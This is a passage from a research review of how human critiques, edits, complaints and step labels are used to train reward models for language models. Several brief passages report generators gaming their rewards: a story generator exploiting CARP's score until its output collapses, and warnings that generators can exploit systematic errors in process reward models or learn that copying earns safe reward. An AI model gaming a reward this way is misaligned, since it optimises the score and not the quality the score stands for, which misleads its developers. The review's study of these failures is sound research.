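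1. Keep replies that contain words of agreement ("indeed", "that's right") or disagreement ("incorrect", "beg to differ"), and replies after which the author edited the answer.
2. If the reply suggests an improvement to a mostly correct answer, require that users voted for both. The thresholds were a net score of 10 for the answer and 2 for the reply.
3. If the reply says the answer is wrong, require that it scored above 2 and higher than the answer itself.
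4. Keep only the highest-scoring reply under each post.
5. Remove offensive replies, replies with links, images or videos, and replies that really address the original question.

Votes here take the place of a second annotator. They measure popularity as well as accuracy, but a reply that gets more votes than the answer it criticises has probably persuaded some people who know the subject. Edits may be better evidence, because the answer's author accepted that something needed to change.

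Even after filtering, the community critiques read like forum posts. In one example, an answer said Microsoft had no plans to support a web-design feature in its browser. The reply begins "You are obviously wrong", gives a relevant fact about the next version and ends with a plea for someone to kill the browser. A paid annotator reviewing a recipe that called for "baking power" explained that this was probably a typo for baking powder, but that the recipe needed baking soda. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe the community data as more informative and diverse than the paid critiques, but also more informal.

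Shepherd, a small language model, was fine-tuned on about 8,000 examples of structured critiques and forum replies, with forum replies making up more than 80%. When human judges compared its critiques with those of other models, its win rate was 72% against Alpaca, a general-purpose model of the same size, 60% against SelFee, which was trained on 178,000 examples of feedback from ChatGPT, and 50% against ChatGPT itself. Shepherd gave very helpful suggestions more often than ChatGPT but also misjudged more answers, calling correct answers wrong or wrong ones correct.

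The researchers trained versions of the model on all the forum data plus roughly 100, 600 or 1,300 paid critiques, and GPT-4 rated the results higher as the number of paid critiques rose. But the total amount of data rose as well, and there was no version with paid critiques alone or with an equal number of extra forum replies in their place. The test questions for this experiment also came from Reddit, which may have favoured a model trained on Reddit data. The experiment therefore supports adding paid critiques to a collection of forum replies, but it does not show that one paid critique is worth more than one reply.

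Some websites attract better criticism without rules set by researchers. For *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) obtained 1,378,696 comments on more than 80,000 unpublished stories from hosts who asked to remain anonymous. Readers had attached each comment to a particular passage, and the researchers also kept a record of each comment's type. They replaced names with generic ones. They also masked any run of four or more words that a comment quoted from the story, because a model could otherwise match comments to passages by the quotation alone. Finally, they removed pairs in which either text was shorter than eight characters (such as "lol" or "good"), about 5.5% of the data.

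A sentiment classifier rated 67% of the responses in Writing Prompts, an older collection of short stories, as positive, compared with 32% on the story sites. Negative comments on the story sites were on average twice as long as positive ones, and 3% of them were potentially insulting, compared with 17% in Writing Prompts. Writers on these sites presumably wanted criticism, and readers expected to give it. The setting in which people comment can thus partly replace written instructions, although the two groups of commenters may have differed in other ways.

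Matiana and colleagues used the comments to train CARP, a model with two encoders. One encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a comment. Training makes the two lists similar when the comment was written about that passage and dissimilar when it was written about another. A user can then write a new comment, such as "This kind of drags on", and use CARP to measure how well it fits a story.

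In principle, that similarity can serve as a reward for any quality that someone can put into words. Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a small story generator with PPO. For some criteria, the generator learned to exploit the score and its output collapsed. For others, it learned nothing because CARP gave most stories middling scores, so PPO could not distinguish better stories from worse ones.

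To make the reward more reliable, the researchers sorted the comments into categories. A clustering algorithm found 91 groups of similar comments but left half of the comments ungrouped. The researchers read samples from each group, discarded the ambiguous ones, merged duplicates and chose six distinct categories, with 1,000 examples each. Retraining CARP on these gave a clearer reward. In a study with human participants, the resulting generator matched requested qualities better than a prompted model more than twenty times its size. A version using the original CARP could also outperform the larger model, so the unsorted comments still provided a useful, though unreliable, reward.

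### Complaints in chat logs

Chatbot users often criticise answers, usually without meaning to give feedback. For example, a user who asks for a label on a chart's vertical axis has shown that the first chart lacked one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such remarks in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors compare anonymous models.

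The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for missing information. Two of them independently labelled about 54 conversations, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

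People can therefore recognise this feedback fairly reliably, but reading a million conversations requires software. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages with feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. A developer who relied on this detector would miss most of the feedback and train on many messages that contain none.

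Users also have aims that a developer may not share. On the comparison website, the requests that drew praise were of lower quality than average, and in both collections they were slightly more toxic. The researchers found examples of users praising a model for answering a request it should have refused. *WildReward* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which users complain about a justified refusal. To address this, it adds a step that looks for unspoken signs of satisfaction and another that checks whether a refusal was justified, and both improved the resulting reward models. Complaints about justified refusals are probably rare, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Even so, a few hundred such examples could teach a model to answer requests it should refuse.

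Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that someone complained. They took 1,000 conversations with negative feedback from each collection and had a stronger model write a new answer to the original request. In one condition the stronger model saw the old answer and the complaint; in the other it saw only the request. A reward model compared the results on the comparison website's conversations:

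| Comparison | Judged with the complaint in view | Judged on the request alone |
|---|---|---|
| New answer without the complaint beats the old answer | 81% | 86% |
| New answer with the complaint beats the old answer | 89% | 61% |
| New answer with the complaint beats the one without it | 48% | 19% |

Most of the improvement over the old answers evidently came from using a stronger model. Even when the reward model was given the complaint, it did not rate the answers that took it into account higher. When it judged by the original request alone, it rated them higher in only 19% of cases, perhaps because many complaints include a wish that was not in the request. When the answers were used for fine-tuning, taking complaints into account helped on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

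Detection errors weaken this evidence against user complaints. If the detector performed as it did on the labelled conversations, many of the 1,000 "complaints" were not complaints, which would dilute any benefit from the real ones. An experiment with human-verified complaints would show whether the problem is the feedback or the detection.

### Experts and crowds judging translations

Comparisons between collections such as Shepherd's change many things at once. Paid critics work under rules, but they may also be more skilled, have more time and see a correct answer. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, came closer to separating structure from expertise. They took ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs from a 2020 evaluation campaign, including some by human translators, and compared four ways of judging them:

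- the campaign's own scores from 0 to 100, by researchers and translators for English–German and by crowd workers for Chinese–English;
- scores from 0 to 6 by crowd workers;
- scores from 0 to 6 by professional translators;
- MQM error spans, with categories and severities, by other professional translators.

The two groups of professionals had six members for each language pair, and three of them judged every segment. The 0-to-6 scores from crowd workers came from one rater per segment. Freitag and colleagues treat the error annotations as the standard for the other methods. Their rankings of the ten sets make it possible to count how many pairs each method puts in the opposite order from the error annotations:

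| Method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign scores | 16 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1 of 45 | None of 45, with one tie |

The last two rows differ mainly in who did the rating, and the results change a lot, at least for Chinese–English. Crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations seventh out of ten (the campaign had no score for the other), while both groups of professionals ranked the human translations first and second. Crowd workers were also lenient. For English–German, their average scores ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

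Replacing professionals' scores with professionals' error annotations changes the structure of the task but not the level of expertise, and it made almost no difference to the rankings. Freitag and colleagues accept that professionals' scores are good enough for ranking systems in a campaign, but argue that error annotation is better at separating systems of similar quality. Their example is two Chinese–English systems that are only 0.04 apart on the professionals' scale and further apart in error points. However, the two scales have different units. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems on each scale, the gap is about 30% for the scores and 35% for the error points, a difference small enough that rounding could account for it.

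The methods do diverge on individual segments, where professional scores and error annotations had a correlation of only about 0.5. That correlation can't show which method is more accurate, but agreement between annotators hints that error annotation is. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that pairs of annotators in Freitag's study agreed at 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English when they marked errors, significantly better than when they gave simple scores. These segment-level differences matter more for training than the rankings do, because a reward model learns from judgments of individual outputs, not from averages over 2,000 of them.

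### Design critiques with and without a rubric

*Structuring, Aggregating, and Evaluating Crowdsourced Design Critique* (Luther, Tolentino and colleagues, 2015) tested more directly how rules affect written critiques of visual designs. The research began with three small pilots on Mechanical Turk, each with three workers. In the first, workers wrote whatever they liked about eight designs, and only 5 of their 65 responses met the researchers' standard, which required a critique to refer to a design principle, be specific and suggest an action. Workers in the second pilot did little better with separate boxes for the problem and the reason it was a problem. Those in the third received checklists of ready-made criticisms, and they agreed with one another on 65% of the issues in one list and 52% in another.

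The pilots are suggestive, but checklist agreement and comment quality are different measures, and each pilot had different workers. The researchers still built a system around the checklist, with 70 statements under seven principles such as readability and balance. Workers choose a statement, mark the relevant area of the design and can add their own comments.

In the first test of this system, 14 crowd workers and three professional designers critiqued three posters by choosing statements from a list of 70. Together, the crowd workers chose 60%, 55% and 45% of the statements that at least one professional had chosen for each poster. As a control, the researchers generated 14 sets of four random statements, which matched 57%, 52% and 30%. That many random picks should cover about 56% of any selection from the list. Most of the crowd's apparent match with the professionals therefore came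 from the length of the list and the number of workers, although the crowd did concentrate on fewer statements and so produced fewer false positives. The professionals also hardly agreed with one another, with kappas between −0.05 and 0.20.

Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016), in *Almost an Expert*, ran a proper experiment on structure. Fifteen design students submitted drafts of a weather display. The researchers hired 12 experts, who had both a design degree and professional experience, and 24 novices, and randomly assigned each critic to work with or without a rubric of eight design principles. A critic with the rubric first picked a principle (or "other") and then wrote a comment. The students rated every critique from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, without knowing who had written it or how:

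| Critics | No rubric | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.74 | 6.65 |
| Experts | 6.83 | 7.02 |

The rubric raised the novices' ratings by about 0.9 points, a statistically significant increase that brought them close to the experts'. The experts' increase was not significant. Yuan and colleagues conclude that rubrics help novices more than experts, but the difference between the two effects was not significant either (p = 0.25). A larger sample might show that experts benefit too.

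The students saw each critique together with the text of its chosen principle, which their instructors had written. For example, a novice's vague remark about black blocks "all over the place" followed a polished sentence on consistent layout. The principles also closely matched the grading criteria for the assignment. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the instructors' writing and the students' interest in their grades, and a language model trained on the novices' own words would not benefit from either.

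Even with the rubric, novices gave weaker reasoning than experts. Among critiques rated 9 or 10, about half of those by experts without the rubric had a strong justification, compared with about 20% of those by novices with the rubric. This matters for training because a generator that learns to fix a fault without learning why it is a fault may not recognise it in a different form.

Ratings of helpfulness can also mislead. In another experiment from their 2015 paper, Luther and colleagues sent crowd critiques to nine entrants in a poster contest and only a brief note of encouragement to nine others. Those who received critiques were more convinced that the feedback had improved their posters (6.25 against 3.67 on the survey scale). But independent raters found no significant difference in the average improvement in quality (0.69 points with critiques and 1.00 without), and they found that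 the posters in the encouraged group had become significantly simpler. The critiques may have led designers to make small repairs when the poster needed a larger change.

### Which comparisons isolate structure

Structure, expertise, pay and filtering could each make one set of critiques more useful than another. The table shows which of these differed in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Structure | Expertise | Pay | Filtering |
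|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd: forum replies and paid critiques | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Freitag and colleagues: crowd scores and professional scores | Same | Changed | Changed | Not reported |
| Freitag and colleagues: professional scores and error annotations | Changed | Same | Not reported | Not reported |
| Yuan and colleagues: experts and novices, both without a rubric | Same | Changed | Changed | Same |
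| Yuan and colleagues: novices with and without a rubric | Changed | Same | Same | Same |
| Castricato and colleagues: story comments before and after sorting | Changed afterwards | Same | None | Changed |

Only three of the comparisons come close to isolating the effect of structure: professionals' scores against error annotations, novices with a rubric against novices without one, and Song and colleagues' experiment, in which the same translators compared translations with and without marking errors. Structure raised the ratings of novices' comments and improved agreement among professionals in some language pairs, but it barely affected how professionals ranked translation systems. One explanation is that rules mainly give novices knowledge that experts already have. Testing this on translations would require crowd workers who mark errors under MQM, a group that Freitag and colleagues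 did not include.

Expertise has a larger effect than structure where both appear. Experts without a rubric scored about 1.1 points higher than novices without one, and professional translators overturned the crowd's Chinese–English ranking. Higher pay could explain part of this. Yuan's experts worked mostly through oDesk, a freelance marketplace, and earned $3.75 per design, while the novices, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, earned $0.75. The experts also wrote about twice as many critiques of each design. None of the experiments varied pay alone, so it is unknown how much more careful the novices would have been if they had earned five times as much.

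The evidence on filtering is also thin, because *Shepherd* did not train a model on unfiltered replies and *HelpSteer3* did not report results with the fourth and fifth annotators' comments included. Both filtering steps in *WildReward* helped, but they address problems specific to chat logs.

None of the comparisons that isolate structure involve written critiques of a language model's output or go on to train a model. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign annotators from one pool to either a form with Saunders's rules or an empty text box, pay both groups for the same amount of time, apply the same filter, and train one model on each group's critiques.

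Structured critiques are easier to turn into training labels than forum replies. A highlighted span can be used directly as a segment label, and a severity rating can be converted to a number. With a forum reply, a person or another model has to find the problem and judge its severity, and may get either wrong.

### Faults that no category foresaw

The main argument for free comments is that whoever writes the rules has to guess the faults in advance. If Saunders's contractors had had only the categories coverage, accuracy and coherence, none would have fit a summary's insulting tone. The "other" category is for such cases, and both design systems have one too. But annotators who work from a list will probably look for what is on it, so an empty "other" category does not show that the list is complete.

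Novices can be useful because they do not share the experts' assumptions. Luther and colleagues cite a 1990 study of usability testing in which experts added problems to their own list after novices pointed them out. In the poster experiment, many of the criticisms that only the crowd made were legitimate, if minor. Rubrics also require specialists in each field to write them, and a rubric for one kind of design may not suit another, as Krause, Garncarz and colleagues note in *Critique style guide*. They therefore tested a method that analyses the language of a comment and guides the critic's style, without a list of principles.

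Chatbot users have a further advantage over annotators because they know what they wanted. Someone who asks for a chart knows that it has to go into a report by the afternoon and that the axis needs a label, while an annotator has to guess what the chart is for. Users also ask questions that no researcher would think to include in a dataset.

It is harder to tell how many free comments report something new, because Castricato and colleagues' algorithm could not place half of the story comments in a group. Those comments might be observations too unusual to form a group or remarks too vague to belong to one, and someone would have to read a sample to find out. If most were specific, a scheme of six categories would omit a large part of what readers object to.

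Free-form comments also show which faults matter most, because many people mention the same ones. Two of Yuan's students said they used repeated criticisms to decide what to work on first. Shepherd's filter discards this information because it keeps only one reply per post. Keeping several independent comments on each answer would preserve it.

Annotation can combine the two approaches, as CH-Wang and colleagues did when they drew their list of reasons from free explanations. Researchers could also ask every annotator to comment before choosing a category, so that the list does not influence what annotators notice. They could then see from comments that fit no category when the list needs a new one.

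## Reward models trained on sentence, phrase and step labels

Annotators label a few thousand outputs, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the generator samples. A reward model learns to predict the labels so that it can score new outputs. When the labels apply to segments, the model has to score each segment instead of the whole answer. Its designers therefore have to choose where in the text the model gives each score and what it should learn from segments that nobody labeled.

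### Three models for three kinds of error

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each error category in QA-Feedback, using about 2,800 annotated answers. All three build on Longformer, a small language model that reads long inputs and classifies them but does not write text. The relevance model, which covers irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text, receives the question and then the answer, with a special separator token in front of every sub-sentence. With a vertical bar for the separator, the input for the sunlight answer would be:

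question: How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth? answer: | The Sun is about 150 million kilometres from the Earth. | Light travels at 30,000 kilometres per second, | so sunlight takes about 83 minutes to arrive. | The Sun is also the largest object in the solar system.

Longformer's representation of a token can draw on the text to its right as well as to its left, so a separator can hold information about the sub-sentence that follows it. A small classification layer converts the representation of each separator into two probabilities, one for "error" and one for "no error". Training minimises

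loss = − Σ log p(human label of segment j)

where the sum runs over the segments. The model scores all the sub-sentences in one pass and sees the rest of the answer while doing so, which it needs in order to recognise a repetition. During reinforcement learning, a sub-sentence earns +1 if the model predicts "no error" and −1 otherwise. This rule discards the model's confidence, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for "no error" earn the same reward.

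The factuality model works on whole sentences. It also receives the Wikipedia passages, because the workers judged facts against them. Workers skipped the fact check for some sentences, such as those they had already marked as irrelevant. Wu and colleagues mask the loss for these sentences, so they stay in the input but the model's predictions for them do not affect training. Labelling them "no error" instead would have taught the model that unchecked statements are true.

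The completeness model targets one type of fault, missing information, but gives a single score for the whole answer because an omission has no segment to label. It trains with the pairwise loss used for holistic preferences, except that the "better" answer in each pair is the one missing less information. Wu and colleagues derived these pairs from the workers' annotations of what was missing.

### Accuracy and the difficulty of the task

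For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a holistic reward model on the same workers' preferences. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the human judgment on development data. The last column gives the baseline accuracy from always picking the more common label or, when comparing two answers, choosing at random. This baseline assumes that the development data have the same mix of labels as the training data.

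| Reward model | What it predicts | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Error or no error in a sub-sentence | 69.6% | About 52% |
| Factuality | Error or no error in a sentence | 77.8% | About 68% |
| Completeness | Which of two answers omits less | 70.9% | 50% |
| Holistic preference | Which of two answers a worker preferred | 57.2% | 50% |

Wu and colleagues cite the preference model's low accuracy as support for their view that holistic judgments of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective. They may well be right, but the four accuracies are for different tasks. The factuality model has the highest accuracy but beats its baseline by only about 10 points, not much more than the preference model's 7. The factuality model's F1 score for finding errors (67.5) is also slightly below the relevance model's (68.5), because errors are rarer among sentences than among sub-sentences.

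The completeness and preference models are the most comparable, since both choose between two answers and train with the same loss, but their pairs differ. The answers in the preference pairs were sampled from one small generator, and many may have been about equally good. If two workers would often disagree about such a pair, no reward model can reliably predict which answer a worker chose. Lack of data is a less likely explanation, because four answers to each of 2,800 questions give up to 16,800 pairs, though ties reduce that number.

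The answer to a narrow question is also easier to predict than the answer to a broad one, regardless of how much it reveals about quality. A reward model could learn to predict almost perfectly whether an answer has more than 50 words, but a generator would learn almost nothing from that label about what people want. The information in the two kinds of label could be compared by combining the three fine-grained scores into one and testing how well the combined score predicts the held-out preferences, on which the holistic model reached 57.2% accuracy.

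Wu and colleagues inspected 20 sub-sentences that the relevance model misjudged, and all of them contained background information. The model rarely misjudged direct answers to the question. Workers agreed on only 83% of the relevance labels, so some of the errors probably occur because there is no firm rule for how much background an answer should include.

The factuality model tends to fail when a sentence rephrases a passage instead of copying it. It does better on direct answers, which contained more than 80% of the labelled factual errors, and it detected over 80% of the errors there. Its weakness with paraphrase still matters for training, since a generator could learn that copying is the safest way to get a high reward.

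### Token rewards from minimal edits

The smallest segment is a single token. Few annotators could sensibly judge every token in an answer, but an edit gives similar information, because it implies that the words removed are worse than their replacements. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a reward model in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*. They took the worse answer from each pair in an existing preference dataset and had an editor improve it with as few changes as possible. The edited and original versions formed a new preference pair.

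In one example, an answer lists oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The edit replaces iron with aluminium and rewrites the later sentence about iron, but leaves the sentence about oxygen and silicon unchanged.

In their experiment, Xu and colleagues had Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, make these edits, although they write of asking annotators for them and people could certainly make them. The results are therefore evidence about edits as a form of feedback, and only indirectly about human feedback.

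The reward model gives every token a reward r, and the score of an answer with T tokens is the average:

R(answer) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Suppose that both versions have the same length and that every token they share gets the same reward in each. The shared tokens then cancel in the pairwise loss, which depends only on

R(edited) − R(original) = (sum of r over the new tokens − sum of r over the replaced tokens) / T

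Training raises the rewards of the new tokens and lowers those of the tokens they replaced. In the sunlight answer, the reward for "300,000" would rise and the reward for "30,000" would fall, while the reward for "150 million kilometres" would not change.

In practice the cancellation is only approximate. A token's reward depends on the text before it, so an edit can change the reward of every token after it, and deleting a clause also changes the length. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously prove that this way of allocating rewards works.

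Their reward model picked the better answer in 85.2% of test pairs, compared with 58.2% for a model trained without the edited data. The paper does not specify whether both models were tested on the same pairs. If the first model was tested on pairs of edited answers and their originals, its test may have been considerably easier, since it could succeed by recognising Claude 2's style.

The researchers then trained LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight generator from Meta, with PPO. Claude compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003:

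| Training data for the reward model | Reward given | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs | One per answer | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs | One per answer | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs | One per token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

Nearly all of the 5.1-point improvement comes from the edited pairs. Using one reward per token instead of one per answer adds 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. The benefit of the edits is uncertain too, because Claude may favour a generator that learned from Claude 2's edits. Xu and colleagues also took the 46.5% from an earlier publication instead of running that baseline themselves. Token rewards may help more with speed. PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four, but the researchers give no time for the edited pairs with one reward per answer, so the edits could also explain the speedup.

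### Step labels in mathematics

Researchers have tested segment labels mainly on mathematical solutions, because these usually come in steps, often one to a line, and a competent reader can often say for certain whether a step is right. They call a reward model trained on step labels a *process reward model*, and one trained only on whether the final answer is right an *outcome reward model*.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a correct solution and a language model's solution, and marked the first step in the model's solution that contained a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. The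 steps before the marked one were labeled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect".

These labels record whether everything in the answer so far is right, so the valid division in the sunlight answer would count as incorrect. It would not under the convention Lambert describes.

Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions after removing about a fifth of the data, mostly because of low agreement between annotators. All the solutions were to problems where the generator's most common answer was wrong, so the annotators spent their time on difficult cases. The outcome reward model needed no annotators. It trained on 96 solutions per problem, and every step in a solution got the same label, based on whether the final answer matched the known one. Because the process reward model had so few labeled solutions, they initialized it with the outcome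 reward model's parameters.

During testing, the generator wrote 96 solutions to each new problem, and the reward model scored them. The scores were added up for each final answer, and the output was the highest-scoring solution that reached the answer with the highest total. For each method, annotators then checked the reasoning in 200 outputs with correct final answers.

| How the output was chosen | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer |
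|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Either reward model helps a great deal, and the difference between them is small. The rates of faulty reasoning are also imprecise. For the process reward model, the rate is 0.5% if two annotators must both find a mistake and 6.5% if only one must.

This seems to be because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels, on which it had trained, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a language model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a faulty process can more easily lead to a highly rated outcome.

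The reward model made more difference when it also trained the generator. A generator that learned only from a few examples and from correct final answers gave faulty reasoning for 12.4% of its correct answers. When the outcome reward model chose its training samples instead, the figure fell to 5.5%. One faulty solution said that a man who changes his face mask several times a day "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still reached the correct final answer. For generators that started from human-written solutions, training with process scores and training with outcome scores gave similar final-answer error rates, 12.9% and 12.7%.

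In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reached a different conclusion with about 80 times as many labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 human step labels on solutions to problems from MATH, which are much harder. They trained the process reward model only on steps up to and including the first mistake. Step labels therefore add no information to an outcome label when a solution is correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is incorrect. Both kinds of label also take similar human effort, because without an answer key a person has to look for a mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

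The process reward model predicts whether a step is correct just after the step's last token. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the step probabilities gives a solution a low score if even one step is bad. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.90 give 0.045. Multiplication also tends to favour short solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 score 0.82 and twenty score 0.67.

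The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

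These two reward models were trained on different solutions. The process model's training set was about a tenth the size of the other's and was selected to include many convincing wrong answers. In a second experiment, the OpenAI team therefore used the large process reward model in place of annotators and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. This comparison is much cleaner, but the labels came from a model and may be easier for small models to learn than human labels.

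The OpenAI team attributes its disagreement with Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind mainly to scale. In its experiments, a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which matches the DeepMind result. Two other differences probably contribute. OpenAI used harder problems, on which most solutions contain a mistake, so learning that a solution is wrong reveals little. DeepMind's process model began as a copy of its outcome model, which would make the two behave alike. In practice, human step labels on a thousand or so solutions may add little to free outcome labels. OpenAI tested its reward models only on choosing among finished solutions and did not train the generator on their scores.

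### Automatic step labels

Later work has largely replaced the annotators. *MM-PRM* (2025), which extends process reward models to problems with images, describes human labels such as those in PRM800K as high in quality but costly, slow to collect and difficult to scale. The most common substitute is Monte Carlo estimation. Software takes a solution up to a given step, has a generator finish it several times, and counts the successes:

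step score = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

After the first sentence of the sunlight answer, perhaps six of eight continuations would give the correct answer of eight minutes, for a score of 0.75. After the false statement about the speed of light, perhaps one in eight would correct the mistake and reach the right answer, for a score of 0.125.

The score measures the generator's chances of success from that point, not whether the step is correct. A correct step gets a low score if what follows is too hard for the generator, and a mistake gets a high one if the generator usually corrects it. The method also needs a final answer that software can check, so it does not apply directly to open-ended text such as a restaurant training programme.

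*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that some researchers now train step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human annotation. The paper itself replaces the learned verifier with programmed checks that test whether each operation's output fits its declared type. These checks need no step labels and make no statistical errors, but they cover only what the type specifies. For example, a speed of 30,000 kilometres per second would pass a check that only requires a speed.

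Process reward models have also slowly spread to new subjects. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. When a model answers questions from retrieved documents, someone also has to check each step against the evidence, as the workers for QA-Feedback did. *BioPRM* (2026) covers laboratory protocols in biology, with a judgment on every annotated step, an error type and a separate verdict on the whole protocol. Much like span labels, these annotations record both where an error occurs and what type it is.

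The resulting models have weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained directly on process reward models' scores can exploit systematic errors in those scores without reasoning any better. Both problems could also affect models trained on human labels, which must generalise from a limited set of solutions too.

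### Segment scores inferred from whole answers

Another approach needs no segment labels of any kind, whether human or automatic. A reward model scores the text up to the end of each sentence, and the change from one score to the next becomes the reward for that sentence. For the sunlight answer, the scores might be:

| Text so far | Score | Reward for the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.0 | |
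| … from the Earth. | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| … about 83 minutes to arrive. | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| … in the solar system. | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Wu and colleagues used the same subtraction in a separate experiment on toxic language, with a ready-made toxicity classifier as the scorer. The subtraction works badly with an ordinary preference-trained reward model, because training adjusts only the score at the end of the answer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured how often such models scored the better of two answers higher when given only the first half of each. They did so between 48% and 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% when given the full answers. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because the worse answer's fault may be in its second half, but accuracy near 50% means the intermediate scores contain almost no information.

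Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, changed the reward model so that training reaches the intermediate scores. A segmentation model first divides the answer into sentences. If s₀ is the score before the first sentence and sᵢ the score after sentence i, the whole answer's score is

R = w₁(s₁ − s₀) + w₂(s₂ − s₁) + … + wₙ(sₙ − sₙ₋₁)

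The model learns the weights w together with the scores. If all the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave w(sₙ − s₀), which is an ordinary holistic reward model. With unequal weights, the intermediate scores remain, so the pairwise loss on whole answers also trains the scores at the ends of sentences.

On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models choose between answers, the sentence-level model was on average 2.7% more accurate than a holistic model with the same base model and training data. On reasoning questions the lead was 7.1%. The researchers then used several reward models to train two generators, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared the trained generators with their starting versions on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts:

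| Reward model and reward | AlpacaEval, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic, one reward per answer | 56.0% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Token-level, one reward per token | 55.1% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| Sentence-level, one reward per answer | 60.3% | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| Sentence-level, one reward per sentence | 60.3% | 71.5% | 63.0% |

The last two rows use the same reward model and differ only in where the generator receives its rewards. For the larger generator, rewards at the end of each sentence raised the win rate by 8 points on AlpacaEval and 4 on Arena-Hard. For the smaller one, they made no difference to the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. Token-level rewards did slightly better than sentence-level ones on Arena-Hard, but with longer answers.

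Nikulkov leaves the architecture alone and adds two terms to the pairwise loss. With s_k for the score after token k and s_end for the final score, they are

0.01 × Σ (s_k − s_end)² + 0.1 × Σ (s_k − s_{k+1})²

for each of the two answers. The left-hand term pulls every intermediate score towards the final one. When many answers begin in the same way and end differently, the value with the smallest average squared error is the mean of their final scores, so s_k becomes a prediction of how an answer that begins like this will turn out. The right-hand term discourages jumps between neighbouring tokens. During training, s_end and s_{k+1} act as fixed targets, so that the extra terms do not spoil the final score.

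With these terms, accuracy on half-answers rose from 60% to 89% for the largest model and from 51% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B, with almost no change in accuracy on full answers. One small model improved only from 52% to 58%. When an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

As Nikulkov notes, such a score reflects how an answer is likely to end, not the intrinsic quality of the text so far. A harmless opening phrase that mostly precedes bad answers will get a low score. The method also did not improve the generator. In PPO, a judge model preferred the new generator's answers in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary one's in 34.3%. But using one frozen model for both rewards and value estimates cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

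### Whether human segment labels can scale

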